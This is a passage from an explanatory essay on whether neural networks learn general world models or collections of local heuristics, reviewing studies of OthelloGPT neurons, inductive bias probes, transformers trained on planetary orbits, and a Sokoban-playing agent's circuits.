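In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the true state of the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. A decision tree makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is C3 empty?", limited here to four in a row. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

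The trees make specific predictions about what each neuron does. If a tree indicates that a neuron responds when a certain diagonal makes H3 legal, switching that neuron off should make the network less likely to predict H3 in those positions, but should have less effect when a row makes H3 legal. Singh and colleagues ran this test for all 60 squares that players can move to, switching off every neuron whose tree matched the chosen pattern.

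| Effect on the legal move's probability | Legal through the chosen pattern | Legal through a different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The neurons are fairly specific, especially away from the centre. Excluding the 12 squares nearest the starting discs, the figures in the last row are 7.7% and 0.76%, a tenfold difference. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even after the researchers switched off every neuron they had matched to the pattern. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms their trees missed. They cite work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that update the ownership of discs from move to move and don't fit this kind of rule.

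The network computes the board in many pieces but seems to keep a single record of the result. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained another. The second probe scored 33%, no better than chance. A network can therefore use many local rules to update one compact, shared representation of the state, and a probe for the board would reveal the representation but not the rules.

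### When many rules amount to one

Readers of Lin and colleagues' post questioned whether a collection of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. One pointed out that an electronic circuit for adding numbers also consists of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. Similarly, a program that uses a loop to check which moves are legal would carry out a long series of local checks. If a network did all those checks at once, a researcher could easily mistake them for unrelated heuristics.

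The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, which is close to Freeborn's measure of organisation by description length. If Othello-GPT had the same rule for every row, shifted from square to square, someone could write the rule once and list the positions where it applies. The description would have to be much longer if each row had its own exceptions.

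Another reader doubted that the network could have learned anything much neater. To work out which discs a move flips, it needs to know who owned them beforehand, which depends on earlier flips. A straightforward program would handle up to 60 moves in order, using each board to calculate the next. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and its earlier layers can't use what its later layers worked out about one position to calculate the next. This design may not be able to do much better than applying rules that are probably right and then making corrections.

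On a fixed board, a complete set of local rules that resolved every conflict correctly would behave exactly like the general rule. Othello-GPT comes very close, since its first choice is almost always a legal move. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors might come from rare positions its heuristics handle badly, but they had not checked. Gaps can do much more harm when an opponent is looking for them, as KataGo's repeated losses to slightly different rings show.

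Even local rules with no gaps differ from a general rule in how an agent must update them when something changes. Suppose going right in the corridor now moves the agent two cells instead of one. An agent with a general rule can update its predictions for every cell by changing that rule once. The lookup agent has to correct a separate entry for each combination of cell and lamp state. Researchers can therefore find out how a network organises what it has already learned by observing how it learns from a few new examples, without identifying its circuits.

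### Testing what a network learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow several. The test examines the network's predictions after further training, whereas the probes described earlier read activations.

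One of their test environments is almost the same as the corridor. An agent starts at the left end of a line of cells and can move left, move right or stay. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move from the previous ones. "Right" and "right, right, left" are different histories, but both end in cell 2, so a network that organises its knowledge by position should tend to treat them alike.

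The test takes four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. For example, every history ending in cell 2 might get a 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
3. Have the copy predict labels for histories it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat the process with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the results. If m(x) is the label a copy predicts for history x, they are

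R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for histories that lead to the same state

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for histories that lead to different states

R-IB measures whether the network treats histories that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes histories that lead to different states. A network that gave every history the same label would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

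On a line of five cells, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states (R-IB) and 0.68 for distinguishing them (D-IB), although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did better, at 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, all five network designs scored lower for distinguishing states than they did on the line of cells, but four scored higher for respecting them.

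The networks were more likely to confuse two Othello boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. This resembles the state abstractions described earlier, in which an agent groups states it doesn't need to tell apart to reach its goal. The networks were trained to predict legal moves, so they tended to group boards by their legal moves.

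However, ordinary probes can read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT. A low inductive bias score therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a record of the board. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may pick up other information more readily.

### Whether the scores predict transfer

If a network has organised its knowledge around the board, it should find new tasks about the board easier to learn. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on three such tasks, including saying which player has more discs. They compared pretrained networks with untrained ones that started from random weights. The table shows three of the five designs. (Mamba-2 is a recent alternative to the transformer.)

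| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy: who has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| Simple recurrent network, pretrained | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transferred better. They combined the two scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on the new tasks. But they give only the absolute value of each correlation. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks gives almost the same sizes, but all three are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate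 on the new tasks. The untrained recurrent network is an outlier, with a ratio of about 23 when no other exceeds 5, but the correlations remain negative without it.

These figures don't support using the ratio to predict transfer. They also show that the test can miss useful knowledge. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 points, so the transformer must have learned something relevant to the board, yet its R-IB didn't change and its D-IB fell.

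### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The best-known result from the same paper concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their paths predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other kinds of motion:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn to rely on the quantities in Newton's law.

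A transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the sun and planets, given their earlier positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. But the inductive bias probe, adapted for continuous quantities, showed that the model often generalised differently for systems in similar physical states and similarly for systems in very different states.

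The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

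That comparison favours the simple method, because the transformer never received the masses. It had to infer them from the motion, but a planet much lighter than its sun moves almost the same way whatever its mass. The researchers partly compensated by giving the transformer two correct forces from each test system, leaving it to work out how force changed with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

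The changing formulas are weaker evidence that the network used different laws for different samples. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when the predictions follow no simple law, and small differences between samples can then produce very different formulas. The safer conclusion is that the network didn't generalise from these examples as Newton's law would require.

### Making Newtonian forces appear

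Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which were close together. A linear probe recovered the bins' positions from the network's representations with an R² of only 0.86. In those representations, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, which would make it difficult to calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

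Ziming Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits and made three changes:

- They supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions were similar from the start.
- They added noise to past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and planets fell into the sun or flew away.
- They limited the network to the two most recent positions.

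The third change follows from Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions give the planet's recent movement, and the force gives the correction. Anything earlier is unnecessary.

The first two changes did not make the network represent force precisely. When the network had access to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. When it had access to only two, the R² was about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The researchers conclude that the network with 100 positions had learned Kepler's approach and the network with two had learned Newton's.

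The network with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy therefore wouldn't favour the more general law here, so Liu and colleagues had to restrict the network's access to past positions to make it learn that law. They expect the Newtonian network to predict unfamiliar kinds of motion better, but did not test this.

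The reply makes Vafa and colleagues' result look less like a general limit of training on prediction, because the choice of symbols clearly made the problem harder. The reply also shows that a network can fail a test for one model because it has learned another, in this case an ellipse, which is a general rule. The inductive bias probe compares a network only with the world model that researchers specify, so a low score doesn't distinguish a network that has learned a different general rule from one that has learned a collection of local heuristics.

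But the reply doesn't show that the new network would pass the original test. Its planets all orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which can find quantities that a network doesn't use. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long history but also trained the network to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its predicted orbits, but across their experiments, more accurate physical readouts did not always lead to better long-range predictions.

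### The missing evidence on agents

All the networks in these experiments learned to predict the next word, move or position. Agents trained on reward may organise their knowledge differently, and there are very few detailed circuit studies of them. The most complete is Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study of the agent that plans in Sokoban. The related circuit studies they discuss mostly examine language models, image classifiers and very small networks trained on tasks such as addition.

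The Sokoban agent's knowledge is general across squares but fragmented across directions. The agent applies the same weights to every square, so anything it learns about pushing a box on one square holds for the rest of the board. This generality comes mostly from the network's design, not from training. The agent had to learn separate weights for different directions. Of the 20 channels that represent the paths of boxes, three are for pushes up, six for down, five for left and six for right. A single rule, that a push moves the box one square in the direction of the push, would cover all four directions.

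The agent also treats directions unequally when it chooses between two routes for a box. When the routes are equally good, "down" suppresses "right". Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by removing the weights between the two sets of channels, after which both routes stayed active.

This analysis has an advantage over most of the evidence from Othello and arithmetic. The researchers explained part of the mechanism from the weights, so their account of that part should hold for any level, whereas the effects of switching off neurons are known only for the cases tested. But the researchers couldn't identify the role of 21 of the 96 channels, and a weight that has a clear function may have others too.

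An experiment modeled on the inductive bias probe could test whether the agent's knowledge of the four directions is connected. Researchers could retrain the agent on levels where it can push only to the right and each push moves a box two squares. They could then check whether it also plans for two-square moves when pushing up, down or left. If it does, it probably has some shared rule for pushing. If only its plans for pushes to the right have changed, it would be more like the lookup agent, with a separate rule for each direction. Running the same test on a network trained to predict Sokoban positions would show whether the training objective makes a difference.
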